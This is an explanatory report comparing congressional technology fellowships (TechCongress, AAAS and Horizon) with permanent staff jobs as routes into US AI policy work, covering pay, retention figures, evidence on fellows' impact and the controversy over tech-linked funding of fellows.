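# Congressional technology fellowships and permanent staff jobs as routes to influence on AI policy

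## How do congressional fellowships differ from permanent staff jobs?

A congressional fellow works full time in a congressional office, called the host office, for a fixed term, usually one or two years. An outside organisation, called the sponsor, selects and trains the fellow and normally pays the salary. Congress itself pays permanent staff, and their jobs have no end date. Engineers and scientists who want to influence United States policy on artificial intelligence (AI) can enter Congress by either route, and some use a fellowship to get a permanent job.

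Three fellowship programmes recruit people with technical backgrounds for this kind of work. TechCongress, a nonprofit, places technologists only in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the much larger Science & Technology Policy Fellowships, which place most of their fellows in executive branch agencies. The Horizon Fellowship focuses on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, and places fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks.

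### Who works on legislation

Each of the 100 senators and 435 representatives has a personal office, with a small policy team and other staff who handle press, scheduling and constituents' problems. Committees employ their own staff, who do much of the drafting and negotiating of bills in the committee's field. Party leaders, such as the Speaker of the House, also have policy staff, who help decide which bills reach a vote.

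Members of Congress hire their own staff and set their own employment policies, so titles and duties differ from one office to the next. *Congressional Staff* (2025) is a good guide to the jobs. For it, analysts at the Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research agency, coded 1,377 advertisements that personal offices had posted since about the end of 2014.

The usual career path starts with the staff assistant, who answers phones, greets visitors and arranges tours. A legislative correspondent researches and drafts replies to constituents' letters. Offices generally treat this as an entry-level job and ask for two years' experience at most. Staff first do substantial policy work as legislative assistants, who each cover one to nine policy issues, draft bills and amendments, write memos for the member and meet advocacy groups. The legislative director ranks above the assistants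 and runs the policy team. In the Senate, the director manages 12 to 18 people, and offices typically want three to eight years of Capitol Hill experience. An experienced aide may also move to a committee as a professional staff member, who covers a narrower field and is usually more involved in writing bills.

This ladder is awkward for a mid-career engineer. Most advertisements for legislative assistants and more senior staff call for experience in Congress or with the legislative process, which ten years at a software company do not provide. The advertisements are an imperfect record of who gets hired, because some offices take legislative assistants with no Hill background and many vacancies are never publicly advertised. But an outsider who starts at the bottom of the ladder may begin by answering mail. A fellow skips those junior jobs. TechCongress (2026) advertises a post in which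 the fellow reports directly to a senior aide, such as a legislative director, and researches policy, writes legislation and prepares hearings from the start.

### TechCongress and the 2013 cybersecurity vote

Travis Moore founded TechCongress because of a failed search for technical expertise within Congress. In 2013 Moore was working for Representative Henry Waxman, and the House was about to vote on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, a bill on how companies and the government could share information about cyber threats. To recommend a vote, Moore had to understand what counts as personally identifiable information and what anonymising data would involve for the Department of Homeland Security or a private company. In *Professionalizing & Enriching the Congressional Internship and Fellowship Experience*, Moore (2021) told a House committee that a search within Congress found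 no staff with the expertise to help. Moore went to a technology company's lobbyist for advice instead.

The fellowship is meant to address the problem that Waxman's office faced. The office could easily get technical advice, but only from someone whose employer had a stake in the answer. Moore estimated in 2021 that fewer than 20 of nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology. That is a five-year-old personal estimate from the head of an organisation whose purpose is to fill the gap. Moore blamed recruitment, not a shortage of willing people. In the previous year 865 technologists had applied to TechCongress, but the usual ways into Congress were family connections, campaign work and unpaid internships. Moore's own first internship, in 2004, came through a father who had worked in the Senate.

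For 2027, TechCongress offers two tracks. Early-career fellows have two to six years of experience after their first degree, including graduate study. Senior fellows have at least eight years. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, applicants must be US citizens or eligible for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, which defers deportation for some people who came to the country as children. They don't need a policy background or a computer science degree, but they must understand how technology works and be able to explain it to people who don't. Senior fellows serve from January to December and can extend their stipend by a month. Early-career fellows serve from January to October, with an optional extra two weeks.

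Fellows spend the first three weeks training in procedure, memo writing and oversight letters, then about three weeks interviewing with offices. TechCongress arranges meetings, but fellows do most of the searching themselves, and the organisation reports that every fellow so far has found a place. It aims to place equal numbers in Democratic and Republican offices (TechCongress, 2026).

Of the 15 fellows in 2026, ten joined personal offices, five in each chamber, and five joined House committees. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists AI in the portfolios of nine. Elizabeth Merrigan, for example, covers AI governance and online safety for Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and Hope Mango works on AI and semiconductors for the Republican majority staff of the House select committee on China.

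### The AAAS fellowships

AAAS began its fellowship programme in 1973 with seven fellows, all in congressional offices, according to its *Program History*. For 2025–26, it chose 148 fellows, including 102 for the executive branch and 38 for Congress, according to its *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). Six of those 38 belong to an AI cohort that AAAS created to get specialists to legislators quickly.

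Applicants to the AAAS fellowship need a doctorate or, if they are engineers, a master's degree and long experience, and they generally need US citizenship. The fellowship year runs from September to August. In *Rashada Alexander Prepares the Next Generation of Science Policy Leaders*, an interview in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme's director described a "free-agency principle" under which AAAS gives fellows information and interviews, but they pick their own placements, and no funder may tell them what to work on.

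The label "AAAS fellow" is used loosely in Congress. Some 30 scientific societies are partners in the programme, and many congressional fellows belong to one of them. The American Geophysical Union (AGU) is a typical partner. AAAS coordinates, but AGU "selects, sponsors and supports" its own fellow, according to its *Review Process*. Two fellows who attend the same AAAS orientation may therefore have been chosen by different selection committees and receive different pay.

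Cuts to the federal government since early 2025 have unsettled the programme, though it is hard to establish by how much. Alexander wrote that spring, in a post reprinted in AAAS's *Mar-Apr 2025* (2025) alumni newsletter, that the changes were affecting current, incoming and former fellows. AAAS gives a class of 281 for 2024–25 and 148 for the following year, but the drop probably isn't a collapse, because the 148 appear to be new fellows only. Alexander told *Issues in Science and Technology* that AAAS normally takes 150 to 200 new fellows a year and has about 300 in all, presumably because many stay for a second year. That would put the 2025–26 intake just under the usual range. AAAS's release does not include the number of 2024–25 fellows who were able to renew, which would show the damage.

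The places where fellows can work have changed. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* does not list the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025, among the host agencies for 2026–27. AAAS sought private partners in mid-2025 and started a pilot, the Pathways to Policy Fellowship, that sent six people to nonprofits, companies and think tanks. Fellows who hope to stay on at an agency also face a shrinking federal workforce. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science*, 10,109 federal employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left between December 2024 and the end of 2025. Congressional fellowships are less exposed to these changes because societies and foundations pay for many of them. Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) reports that AAAS was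 again recruiting an AI cohort for Congress for 2026–27.

### The Horizon Fellowship

Horizon recruits from a wider range of ages and backgrounds than the other two. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* lists three levels of fellow for 2027. Junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time work experience and no doctorate. They serve six months and can work only at think tanks, not in Congress. Fellows have a doctorate or at least three years of relevant experience, and serve 12 months with the possibility of a second term. Senior fellows, a level Horizon added this year, have at least 12 years of experience, including substantial leadership, and serve for the same length of time as fellows, also with the possibility of a second term.

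Horizon asks for knowledge of a technology but no particular degree, and it has taken historians and lawyers as well as engineers. Fellows must be eligible to work in the United States but need not be citizens, although individual hosts may have stricter rules. Applicants choose a track (executive branch, Congress or think tank). Fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, so they can keep their jobs. In April and May they look for a host, with introductions and interview coaching from Horizon, and nearly all find one. Past hosts include the Senate Commerce Committee, the House select committee on China, and the Departments of Commerce and State.

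### Pay

The staff figures below are medians for the House only, from the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* (2025). TechCongress and Horizon published their own stipends for 2027. The AAAS range comes from a grants directory, Grantable's *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Grant*, and is less certain. The table includes the American Educational Research Association (AERA) as an example of a partner society. AERA pays the higher of its two rates to people more than seven years past their doctorate.

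| Position | Annual pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| House staff assistant | $58,920 | 2024 median, in 2025 dollars |
| House legislative correspondent | $66,866 | 2024 median, in 2025 dollars |
| House legislative assistant | $78,605 | 2024 median, in 2025 dollars |
| House legislative director | $120,715 | 2024 median, in 2025 dollars |
| House committee professional staff member | $120,873 | 2024 median, in 2025 dollars |
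| AERA congressional fellow | $70,000 or $80,000 | 12-month stipend |
| TechCongress fellow, early career | $78,000 | 2027 annual rate |
| TechCongress senior fellow | $100,600 | 2027 stipend |
| AAAS fellow | $99,000 to $129,000 | directory listing |
| Horizon fellow | $130,000 | 2027 base salary |
| Horizon senior fellow | $190,000 or more | 2027 base salary |

The pay figures come from different years, which makes the fellowships look slightly better by comparison. Staff also get federal health insurance and a pension, while Horizon adds $17,000 in place of benefits and TechCongress adds up to $425 a month towards health insurance. The early-career TechCongress rate is annual, but the fellowship lasts ten months, so fellows earn $65,000 in total.

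An early-career TechCongress fellow earns almost exactly as much as the median legislative assistant, the staff job that most resembles the fellow's work. A Horizon fellow earns more than the median legislative director. A Horizon fellow who then became a legislative assistant at the median salary would take a pay cut of about 40 per cent, and the staff jobs that pay enough to avoid this usually require more than a year or two of experience in Congress. A generous stipend makes it easier to leave industry for a fellowship, but it also increases the pay cut a fellow would take in moving to a permanent staff job.

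### Who pays, who gives the orders, and what "permanent" means

Unlike a staff member, who has one employer, a fellow is paid by a sponsor and directed by a host office. All three programmes put the host office first. Horizon leaves supervision entirely to the host. *Step 7*, AAAS's applicant agreement for the 2023 class, makes fellows responsible to the host office and its ethics rules and forbids special consideration for any funder, including AAAS. Fellows who come from a company must resign before they start, rather than take a leave of absence. TechCongress has its fellows sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest and holds them to the same House and Senate rules on conduct, gifts and paid speeches as staff. Critics still dispute whether these commitments are enough when a funder has views on AI law.

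The rules differ more once a person leaves. Federal law bars higher-paid congressional staff from lobbying their former office or committee for a year. In 2021 Moore asked Congress to extend its post-employment rules to fellows, including a one-year ban on lobbying the office where they had served, which implies that fellows were then free to do so. Moore also asked for a public register of fellows and their funding, because none existed. The House, by comparison, publishes staff salaries in its accounts.

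Security clearances are another difference. TechCongress warns fellows that committees whose work requires a clearance may be reluctant to host them. For someone interested in military uses of AI, that could rule out some of the most relevant positions in Congress.

A permanent staff job has no set end date, but a member can dismiss an aide at any time. Aides in a personal office also usually lose their jobs if the member loses the seat, and House members face election every two years. Committee staff depend in a similar way on the committee's leaders and on which party holds the majority. A fellow's host can end a placement too, but the sponsor pays the stipend, so the fellow's income does not depend on one politician's election. During the fellowship, a fellow's pay may well be more secure than an aide's.

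When the fellowship ends, the advantage shifts to the aide, whose job has no fixed end date, while the fellow has to find a new one. The host office doesn't pay the fellow's salary but would have to pay a staff member from a limited budget, so it may not have the money to hire a fellow it wants to keep.

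## How long do fellows and staff stay, and what do the figures prove?

By December 2025, 35 of the 130 fellows placed by TechCongress, or 27 per cent, had gone on to permanent staff jobs in Congress, a move known as conversion, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers*. The post describes all 35 as "serving as staffers", but the total adds five conversions in 2025 to 30 earlier ones, and some of the earlier group have probably left Congress. Joel Burke, who became a fellow in 2022, worked in both the House and the Senate and then moved to Mozilla, according to a TechCongress profile, but would still be among the 35 if counted as a conversion.

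The conversion rate has probably not changed much over the years. In 2022, when TechCongress had placed 65 fellows, the trade site MeriTalk reported 15 conversions (23 per cent) and FedScoop reported about 20 (about 31 per cent). The Knight Foundation was then funding a larger programme, and TechCongress hoped to convert a third of the new fellows. The 2025 class met that target. TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows* lists 14 people, so five conversions make 36 per cent, though one more hire would add seven points in a class that small.

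All five went straight into policy jobs. Dhruv Kathuria and Joshua Chavez became legislative assistants in the House, Connor Sandagata became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, and Ilona Bodnar and Rahul Hebbar joined committee staffs. Kathuria and Sandagata may soon need new jobs, because their employers, Representative Jan Schakowsky and Lummis, chose not to run again in 2026 and will leave Congress in January 2027.

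### Why the sponsors' figures cannot be ranked

TechCongress also gives a much higher figure in its profile on a jobs board, where it tells applicants that "over two-thirds of our fellows stay in the public sector". This is a recruitment claim, not a published count. The public sector also includes federal agencies and state governments, which presumably explains why this figure is so much higher than 27 per cent.

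Horizon's figure is higher still, with more than 90 per cent of alumni having moved into full-time roles in policy and government, according to the programme description that Binghamton University carries. A 2025 version of the same text refers to "dozens of alumni", and Horizon has placed just over 80 fellows since 2022, with 35 more in 2026, according to one of its job adverts. The 90 per cent is therefore based on a few dozen people, and even the first of them finished only three or four years ago. It also includes people who spent their fellowship at a think tank or an agency and never worked in Congress.

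AAAS has said in the past that 40 to 50 per cent of its fellows stay in policy in the year after the fellowship. In the headline figures on its alumni page, AAAS reports that 76 per cent of alumni "continued to advocate for specific policy" and 88 per cent gained lasting professional connections. Neither figure measures how many stayed in policy, and the 76 per cent could include a chemistry professor who writes to a senator once a year about research funding.

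| Sponsor | Figure | What counts | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | 27% | Ever took a permanent staff job in Congress | All 130 fellows, all placed in Congress |
| TechCongress | Over two-thirds | Stayed in the public sector | "Our fellows" |
| Horizon | Over 90% | Full-time role in policy or government | Alumni of Congress, agencies and think tanks |
| AAAS, older figure | 40–50% | In policy the year after | Fellows, most of them from agencies |
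| AAAS | 76% | Continued to advocate for specific policy | Alumni |

A fellow who leaves a Senate office for a think tank counts as a success under Horizon's measure but not under TechCongress's first measure. One who leaves for the Commerce Department counts as a success under TechCongress's second measure but not its first. Horizon's 90 per cent figure is therefore consistent with a conversion rate lower than TechCongress's or far higher.

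AAAS recruits mostly people with doctorates, many of whom have an academic career to go back to, while Horizon recruits people who want a career in technology policy. A high retention rate may therefore reflect whom a sponsor picks more than what the fellowship does for them. Separating the two would require knowing what similar people did without a fellowship.

### A study with a comparison group

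*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) made that comparison for four other programmes: Foster America, Govern For America, the Public Rights Project and the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which was long a main route into federal agencies for people with graduate degrees. The study followed 2,141 fellows and finalists in 17 cohorts. Finalists were applicants who reached the last stage but did not get an offer or a placement. The job histories came from public professional profiles and covered the ten years before each person applied and up to nine years after.

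They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. In an invented example, 25 per cent of fellows and 20 per cent of finalists work in government before applying, and 75 and 40 per cent do afterwards. Fellows have gained 50 percentage points and finalists 20, so the estimated effect of the fellowship is 30 points. The gap afterwards is 35 points, but five of those were there before anyone applied. The method also removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a hiring freeze.

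The actual estimate was also 30 percentage points, which is how much more likely fellows were than finalists to hold a federal, state or local government job in the year after the fellowship. The gap then shrank but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began. Fellows were no more likely to be employed and no less likely to be studying, so the programmes seem to have changed where people worked but not whether they did. Finalists more often went into universities (by 12 points), professional services such as consulting and law (7 points) and other private companies (6 points).

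About 57 per cent of finalists got into government anyway at some point after the fellowship period. That figure covers several years and the 30-point gap covers one, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. But it is a reason for caution about the sponsors' figures, because motivated people often find a way in, and some of Horizon's 90 per cent would surely have ended up in policy without Horizon.

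The method assumes that fellows and finalists would have followed the same path if neither had received a fellowship. This is plausible but not certain, because selectors may have recognized and chosen applicants who were already about to commit to public service, and some finalists may have gone unplaced because they took better jobs elsewhere. Either would make the fellowships look more effective than they were.

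The result is also hard to apply to Congress. The four programmes do not include TechCongress, AAAS or Horizon. Linos and colleagues note that in some programmes the agency can hire the fellow directly at the end. A congressional office may lack the money to do so. The effect in Congress is therefore probably smaller, though nobody has measured it.

 

Above all, the study compares a fellowship with no fellowship. The finalists are not people who took staff jobs, so the comparison does not show whether TechCongress or a legislative assistant's post is the better way in. Linos said in an interview with Harvard Kennedy School that fellowships work because they get people past slow and opaque government hiring. The study does not test that explanation, but if it is right, someone who already has a staff offer has less to gain from a fellowship. Nobody can repeat the study on new Presidential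 Management Fellows, because the Trump administration has closed the programme.

### How long staff stay

Permanent staff do not stay long either. The most quoted figure, an average of 3.1 years on Capitol Hill, comes from *Congressional Brain Drain*, a report by the political scientists Furnas and LaPira for the think tank New America. They surveyed nearly 800 congressional staff in 2017 and 2019. About 65 per cent planned to leave Congress within five years, and 43 per cent by the end of the two-year Congress then in session.

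New America's *Overworked and Underpaid* (2020) treats the 3.1 years as the time an average aide spends in Congress. If the figure comes from asking current staff how long they have worked there, it leaves out the time they have yet to serve, which makes it too low. But such a survey also catches more long-serving aides than short-serving ones, which makes it too high. The two errors cancel out if aides are equally likely to leave in every year of service, so 3.1 years is only a reasonable guess at a full stay.

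The Congressional Research Service used payroll records instead of a survey. Its tables cover 2006 to 2016 and show how long people had held their current job title on 31 March of each year.

| Job | Average years in title | Median years in title | In title five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| House staff assistant | 1.7 | 0.9 | 8.5% |
| House legislative correspondent | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| House legislative assistant | 1.7 | 1.2 | 5.0% |
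| House legislative director | 2.3 | 1.7 | 11.7% |
| Senate committee counsel | 2.4 | 1.6 | 13.4% |
| Senate committee professional staff member | 3.5 | 2.3 | 27.9% |

These numbers are lower than 3.1 partly because they count time in one job title, so each promotion starts the count again. An aide who spends a year answering letters and two years as a legislative assistant has three years in Congress but never more than two in one title. The Congressional Research Service warns that its data do not measure whole careers, but they are more useful for comparing jobs. Its companion tables show that Senate committee professional staff had held their posts about twice as long as House legislative assistants, and that more than a quarter of the committee staff had held theirs for at least five years. A former fellow who wants to stay in Congress probably has better prospects on a committee.

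However, committee jobs depend on which party has the majority. Before the November 2026 elections, Irwin (2026) pointed out in the newsletter Transformer that committee staff supply much of the technical knowledge on AI, and that if Republicans lost the House, Democrats would choose most of the few AI experts there.

More recent data measure turnover rather than length of stay. Hetrick (2023), in *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst*, analysed pay records for LegiStorm, a company that sells data on Congress. House staff turnover was 55 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2020, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Retention improved by 8 per cent in 2022, when the House raised office budgets and set a minimum salary of $45,000, but turnover was still the second highest since at least 2001. LegiStorm (2026) counted a record 866 members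 and staff who left Congress for lobbying in 2025, 60 per cent more than in 2024.

A new dataset, HillClimbers, could eventually give a better answer. Omar Awan, who spent more than 22 years in the House's administrative office, built it from the House's public spending records. It standardises thousands of job titles and tracks people from one role to the next, which would overcome the main weakness of the Congressional Research Service tables. *Testimony of Omar Awan* (2026), given to a House subcommittee in March, described the method but gave no tenure figures. Roll Call's *Can knowledge be power?* (2026) reported that Awan has also been working on an index that would rank every office by stability. Applicants could use it to avoid offices that lose staff quickly.

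HillClimbers has produced one retention figure so far. Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* reports that only 13 per cent of House interns since 2009 stayed or came back. That is half the TechCongress conversion rate, but most interns stay only a few months and many are students, so we can infer little from it about how an experienced engineer would fare.

People disagree about why staff leave. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that campaigns for government transparency, told Roll Call that there are "huge financial incentives" to go to the private sector. Brant (2024), in *Polarization and the Ties That Bind*, surveyed staff, checked 12 months later who had left, and found that low pay mattered less than the damage polarisation did to their job satisfaction. An engineer who can live on a congressional salary may still leave because of polarisation.

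Some staff who leave Congress keep working on policy. Furnas and LaPira report that in the New America surveys, 40 to 45 per cent of staff expected their next job to be in the private sector, and about half of those wanted to become lobbyists. Under a broad enough definition of policy work, a lobbyist would count as retained. Comparing Horizon's 90 per cent with the 65 per cent of staff who plan to leave Congress would therefore be unfair to staff, many of whom will go on working on legislation from outside.

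### A rough estimate of years in policy work

The figures do allow a rough estimate of how much policy work in Congress each route yields. This is an illustration, not a finding. Take a fellow who serves one year, has a 27 per cent chance of conversion and, after converting, stays for the average 3.1 years:

1 + (0.27 × 3.1) = 1.8 years

If a junior hire stays 3.1 years but spends the first one or two on phones, letters and other administrative work, that leaves 1.1 to 2.1 years for policy work, about as much as a fellow gets.

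The result depends heavily on how long staff stay. An extra year adds a full year to the junior hire's total but only about three months to the fellow's, because most fellows never move into permanent staff jobs. The estimate of 3.1 years may be too low. LegBranch's *Which House offices had the highest staff turnover in 2017?* gives a median turnover of 18.75 per cent for that year. If that share left every year, the average stay in an office would be about 5.3 years. But the turnover figure leaves out members who quit during the year and appears to include staff in home districts, so 5.3 years probably overstates how long a policy aide stays.

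| Average stay of staff | Fellow's years of policy work | Junior hire's years of policy work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.5 | 0 to 1.0 |
| 3.1 years | 1.8 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| 5.3 years | 2.4 | 3.3 to 4.3 |

The simple subtraction also slightly underestimates the junior hire's policy work, because it counts someone who quits after six months as having done a negative amount when the true amount is zero. If staff are equally likely to leave at any time, correcting this raises the junior hire's range from 1.1–2.1 years to about 1.6–2.2.

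The fellow's total depends on the programme. An early-career TechCongress fellow serves ten months and spends about six weeks of them on training and interviews, which lowers the estimate from 1.8 years to 1.6. Using the 2025 class's conversion rate would instead raise it from 1.8 to 2.1. A second year as a fellow, which Horizon allows, would add more to the total than the chance of conversion does.

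The estimate changes most for someone who can skip the junior jobs. An engineer hired directly as a legislative assistant or committee professional would do an estimated 3.1 years of policy work, compared with 1.8 for a fellow. Few of these jobs are open to people who have never worked in Congress, but for someone who is offered one, a fellowship may not provide more time on policy.

The 1.8-year figure is an average. On these assumptions, about three in four fellows leave Congress after one year, and the rest serve about four. The estimate does not account for the odds of getting in by either route, any later return to Congress, or any policy work done elsewhere. It also counts a year spent on minor amendments the same as a year spent negotiating a major AI bill.

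## What can fellows and staff change, and what lasts after they leave?

Congressional fellows work on letters, hearings and meetings more often than on bills. The most detailed evidence is *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), an evaluation for which David Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven of the senior aides who supervised them. TechCongress commissioned it, and Shorr did not set out to judge performance or look for weaknesses, so the interviews are a better guide to how fellows work than to how much they achieve.

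When Shorr asked the fellows which tools they had used, seven mentioned letters from their member to an agency or company, six mentioned hearings and five mentioned meetings with visitors to the office. Only two mentioned bills, and one mentioned amendments. Five of the ten were in about their third month, which is early to have worked on a bill, so fellows may do more over a full year than these counts suggest. The fellows disagreed about how much letters achieve. One thought letters shamed the recipients into acting, while another thought an office that really cared about a problem should legislate.

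Fellows were particularly well suited to meetings. Some committee offices see lobbyists and other visitors almost constantly, and a fellow who knows the technology can tell when a visitor's claim is wrong. Moore needed that kind of help in 2013.

Fellows took on real work quickly. In the first month, one noticed that an agency had failed to update privacy protections as the law required. Another did a departed colleague's job until the office found a replacement. But when Shorr asked about longer fellowships, people described fellows "hitting stride" after a year. Early-career TechCongress fellows now leave before that point, perhaps before they become most useful. The second year that Horizon allows could be more useful to an office than the first.

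Supervisors disagreed about whether fellows are suited to political work. One office had a firm rule against giving them politically charged assignments, while an aide elsewhere thought fellows had better political instincts than people assumed. Another supervisor said fellows often fail to ask whether a proposal will get any attention or make a difference to voters at home. In 2018, most of the people Shorr interviewed did not see technology as especially partisan, apart from net neutrality. AI is more contentious now, and an office that bars fellows from politically charged work might keep them away from questions such as whether federal law should override state AI laws.

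Some fellows worked in offices where staff fought over credit. A supervisor who had also managed AAAS fellows thought the AAAS fellows struggled to work outside their research specialty and knew less about government than TechCongress fellows did. This is one person's opinion in an evaluation for TechCongress, but someone coming straight from a doctorate might take it as a warning.

### What became of some fellows

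Chris Soghoian became a fellow in Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2017, then joined the staff and became its senior technologist and senior adviser for privacy and cybersecurity. Soghoian had already spent four and a half years at the American Civil Liberties Union, but recalled in *Meet the Fellows* having briefed congressional staff and attended hearings without ever really understanding how Congress worked. An engineer with no background in advocacy would start out knowing even less about it.

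Victoria Houed, a software engineer, worked on AI as one subject among many during a fellowship in Congress. Houed had hoped to work on consumer protection, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), but ended up in the office of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. In an interview with TechPoint during the fellowship, Houed listed AI, data privacy, autonomous vehicles, broadband and election security among the subjects that came up. A fellow in the Speaker's office can work on far more bills than one in an ordinary member's office, but presumably has less time for each.

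Julie Lin, a former Microsoft hardware engineer, was a fellow in 2022 and has since left Congress. In TechCongress' *Alumni Spotlight*, Lin described an office with no plan for training newcomers, where staff passed on knowledge by word of mouth and some of it got lost. Lin also missed the numbers that engineers use to tell whether their work is having an effect. That is a serious complaint, because a fellow who goes to Congress to have an impact may never find out whether a year's work mattered. After considering a return to technical work, Lin became an independent consultant on technology policy and is building a tool with another TechCongress alum to map the influences on legislation.

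Fellows who stay on as staff don't necessarily get to specialise in AI. Of the five TechCongress fellows who took staff jobs in 2025, Connor Sandagata has one of the portfolios closest to AI, and his also includes export controls and data centre permits. Dhruv Kathuria's ranges from labour and trade to telecommunications, according to TechCongress. Irwin reported in October 2026 that apparently no representative employed anyone to work on AI alone. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first, by recruiting an AI fellow directly for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

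Sponsors make larger claims for their fellows. TechCongress lists among their achievements "helping organize" the Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which bans imports from the Chinese region of Xinjiang. In New America's *22*, Moore credits fellows with writing the technology provisions of the pandemic relief packages. All of these claims are self-reported, and neither source names the fellows involved. The claim about the hearing is easy to believe, since six of the ten fellows in Shorr's evaluation had worked on hearings. "Driving enactment" is a much stronger claim. Many offices work on a bill before it becomes law, and showing what the fellow added would take evidence from some of them.

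### Where influence comes from, and what ends it

In a 2015 dissertation on congressional staff, Hagedorn traced their influence to closeness to the member, experience, expertise and contacts. Fellows usually arrive with expertise but little of the other three. One of the fellows with the most policy experience told Shorr that success had come from being "an activist more than a technologist", because an activist knows how to break a problem into pieces that Congress can deal with. Expertise can also mislead. Another fellow, who had clashed with two others over an issue in that fellow's own field, became more cautious about subjects outside it.

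How closely staff work with a member depends on the job. Irwin explains that aides in personal offices interpret the committee staff's briefings and adjust them to the member's priorities. These aides therefore work more closely with the person who votes on a bill, while committee staff work more directly on its text. Fellows can do either kind of work, but new ones often imagine that they will talk to the senator every day, which Shorr's interviewees treated as a fantasy.

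The most obvious source of influence that former aides can take with them is their contacts. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the revenue the lobbyist brought in fell by 24 per cent. The fall was immediate and long-lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been senior or had held powerful committee seats. The lobbyists still knew as much about policy and procedure, so clients had probably been paying for access to the senator.

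This suggests that an aide whose standing depends on one politician will lose some of it when that politician leaves. Expertise does not necessarily account for the other 76 per cent, since former aides also know other politicians and their staff. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of influence, and the study covers former staff who became lobbyists, not former fellows.

A fellow who spends a year in an office probably leaves with weaker ties to the member than an aide who stays for five. But fellows train as a group before joining offices across Congress, and Moore told the House committee in 2021 that TechCongress fellows from different parties often went on to work together. Contacts spread over a dozen offices should survive one member's defeat better than contacts in a single office, though nobody has measured whether they do.

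If knowledge passes by word of mouth, as Lin described, the office may keep very little of it after a fellow leaves. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said lawmakers can't build lasting expertise on subjects such as AI because fellows usually go within a year or two (Bordelon 2023, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*). Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but only about half of those could.

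TechCongress has argued that good fellows will persuade Congress to pay for this kind of work itself, and there is some evidence for this. Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen wrote a Technology and National Security Fellowship into the 2020 defence authorisation act, and Moore says they modelled it on TechCongress. It places people with technical degrees in the Defense Department or in congressional offices for a year, and the law treats them as government employees. A team of TechCongress fellows also piloted a digital service for Congress, an idea that leaders of both parties in the House had proposed. Programmes like these can outlast the people who worked on them, but Moore's examples don't show how many offices created a permanent technology post after hosting a fellow.

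### The dispute over outside money

Since 2023, critics have argued that donors who fund fellowships may be buying influence over AI law. Funding fellowships is legal. Fortune (2023) traced the practice to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

The dispute began in October 2023 with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Politico described Horizon as effectively created by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. By then Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading on AI legislation. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard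 Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI.

Some critics objected to Open Philanthropy's long-standing focus on the danger that future AI systems might pose to human survival. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this focus would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. Critics also objected to financial ties with AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Critics thought licensing would protect both companies from smaller rivals. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

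Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship pursues no policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and does not direct fellows to particular offices. There is some doubt about the screening claim, because Open Philanthropy said in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Zwetsloot later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that Horizon turns down donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson denied that licensing would help the leading AI companies, arguing that the rules would burden those companies most.

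Politico established that Horizon fellows worked close to the drafting of AI bills, but it did not identify a provision that any fellow had changed to suit a donor. Some fellows worked on other issues. The one at the Senate Commerce Committee dealt mostly with policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that supports chip manufacturing and research. The committee later hired that fellow full time.

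AAAS had a more obvious problem, because AI companies helped pay for some of its fellows. Bordelon reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had paid about 35 per cent of the cost of the first AI cohort, six fellows who all worked in the Senate. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, had suggested the cohort to the head of AAAS over dinner in July, and the fellows were in their offices by October. AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing or placing them. Stretton was not persuaded, and compared the arrangement to big banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee.

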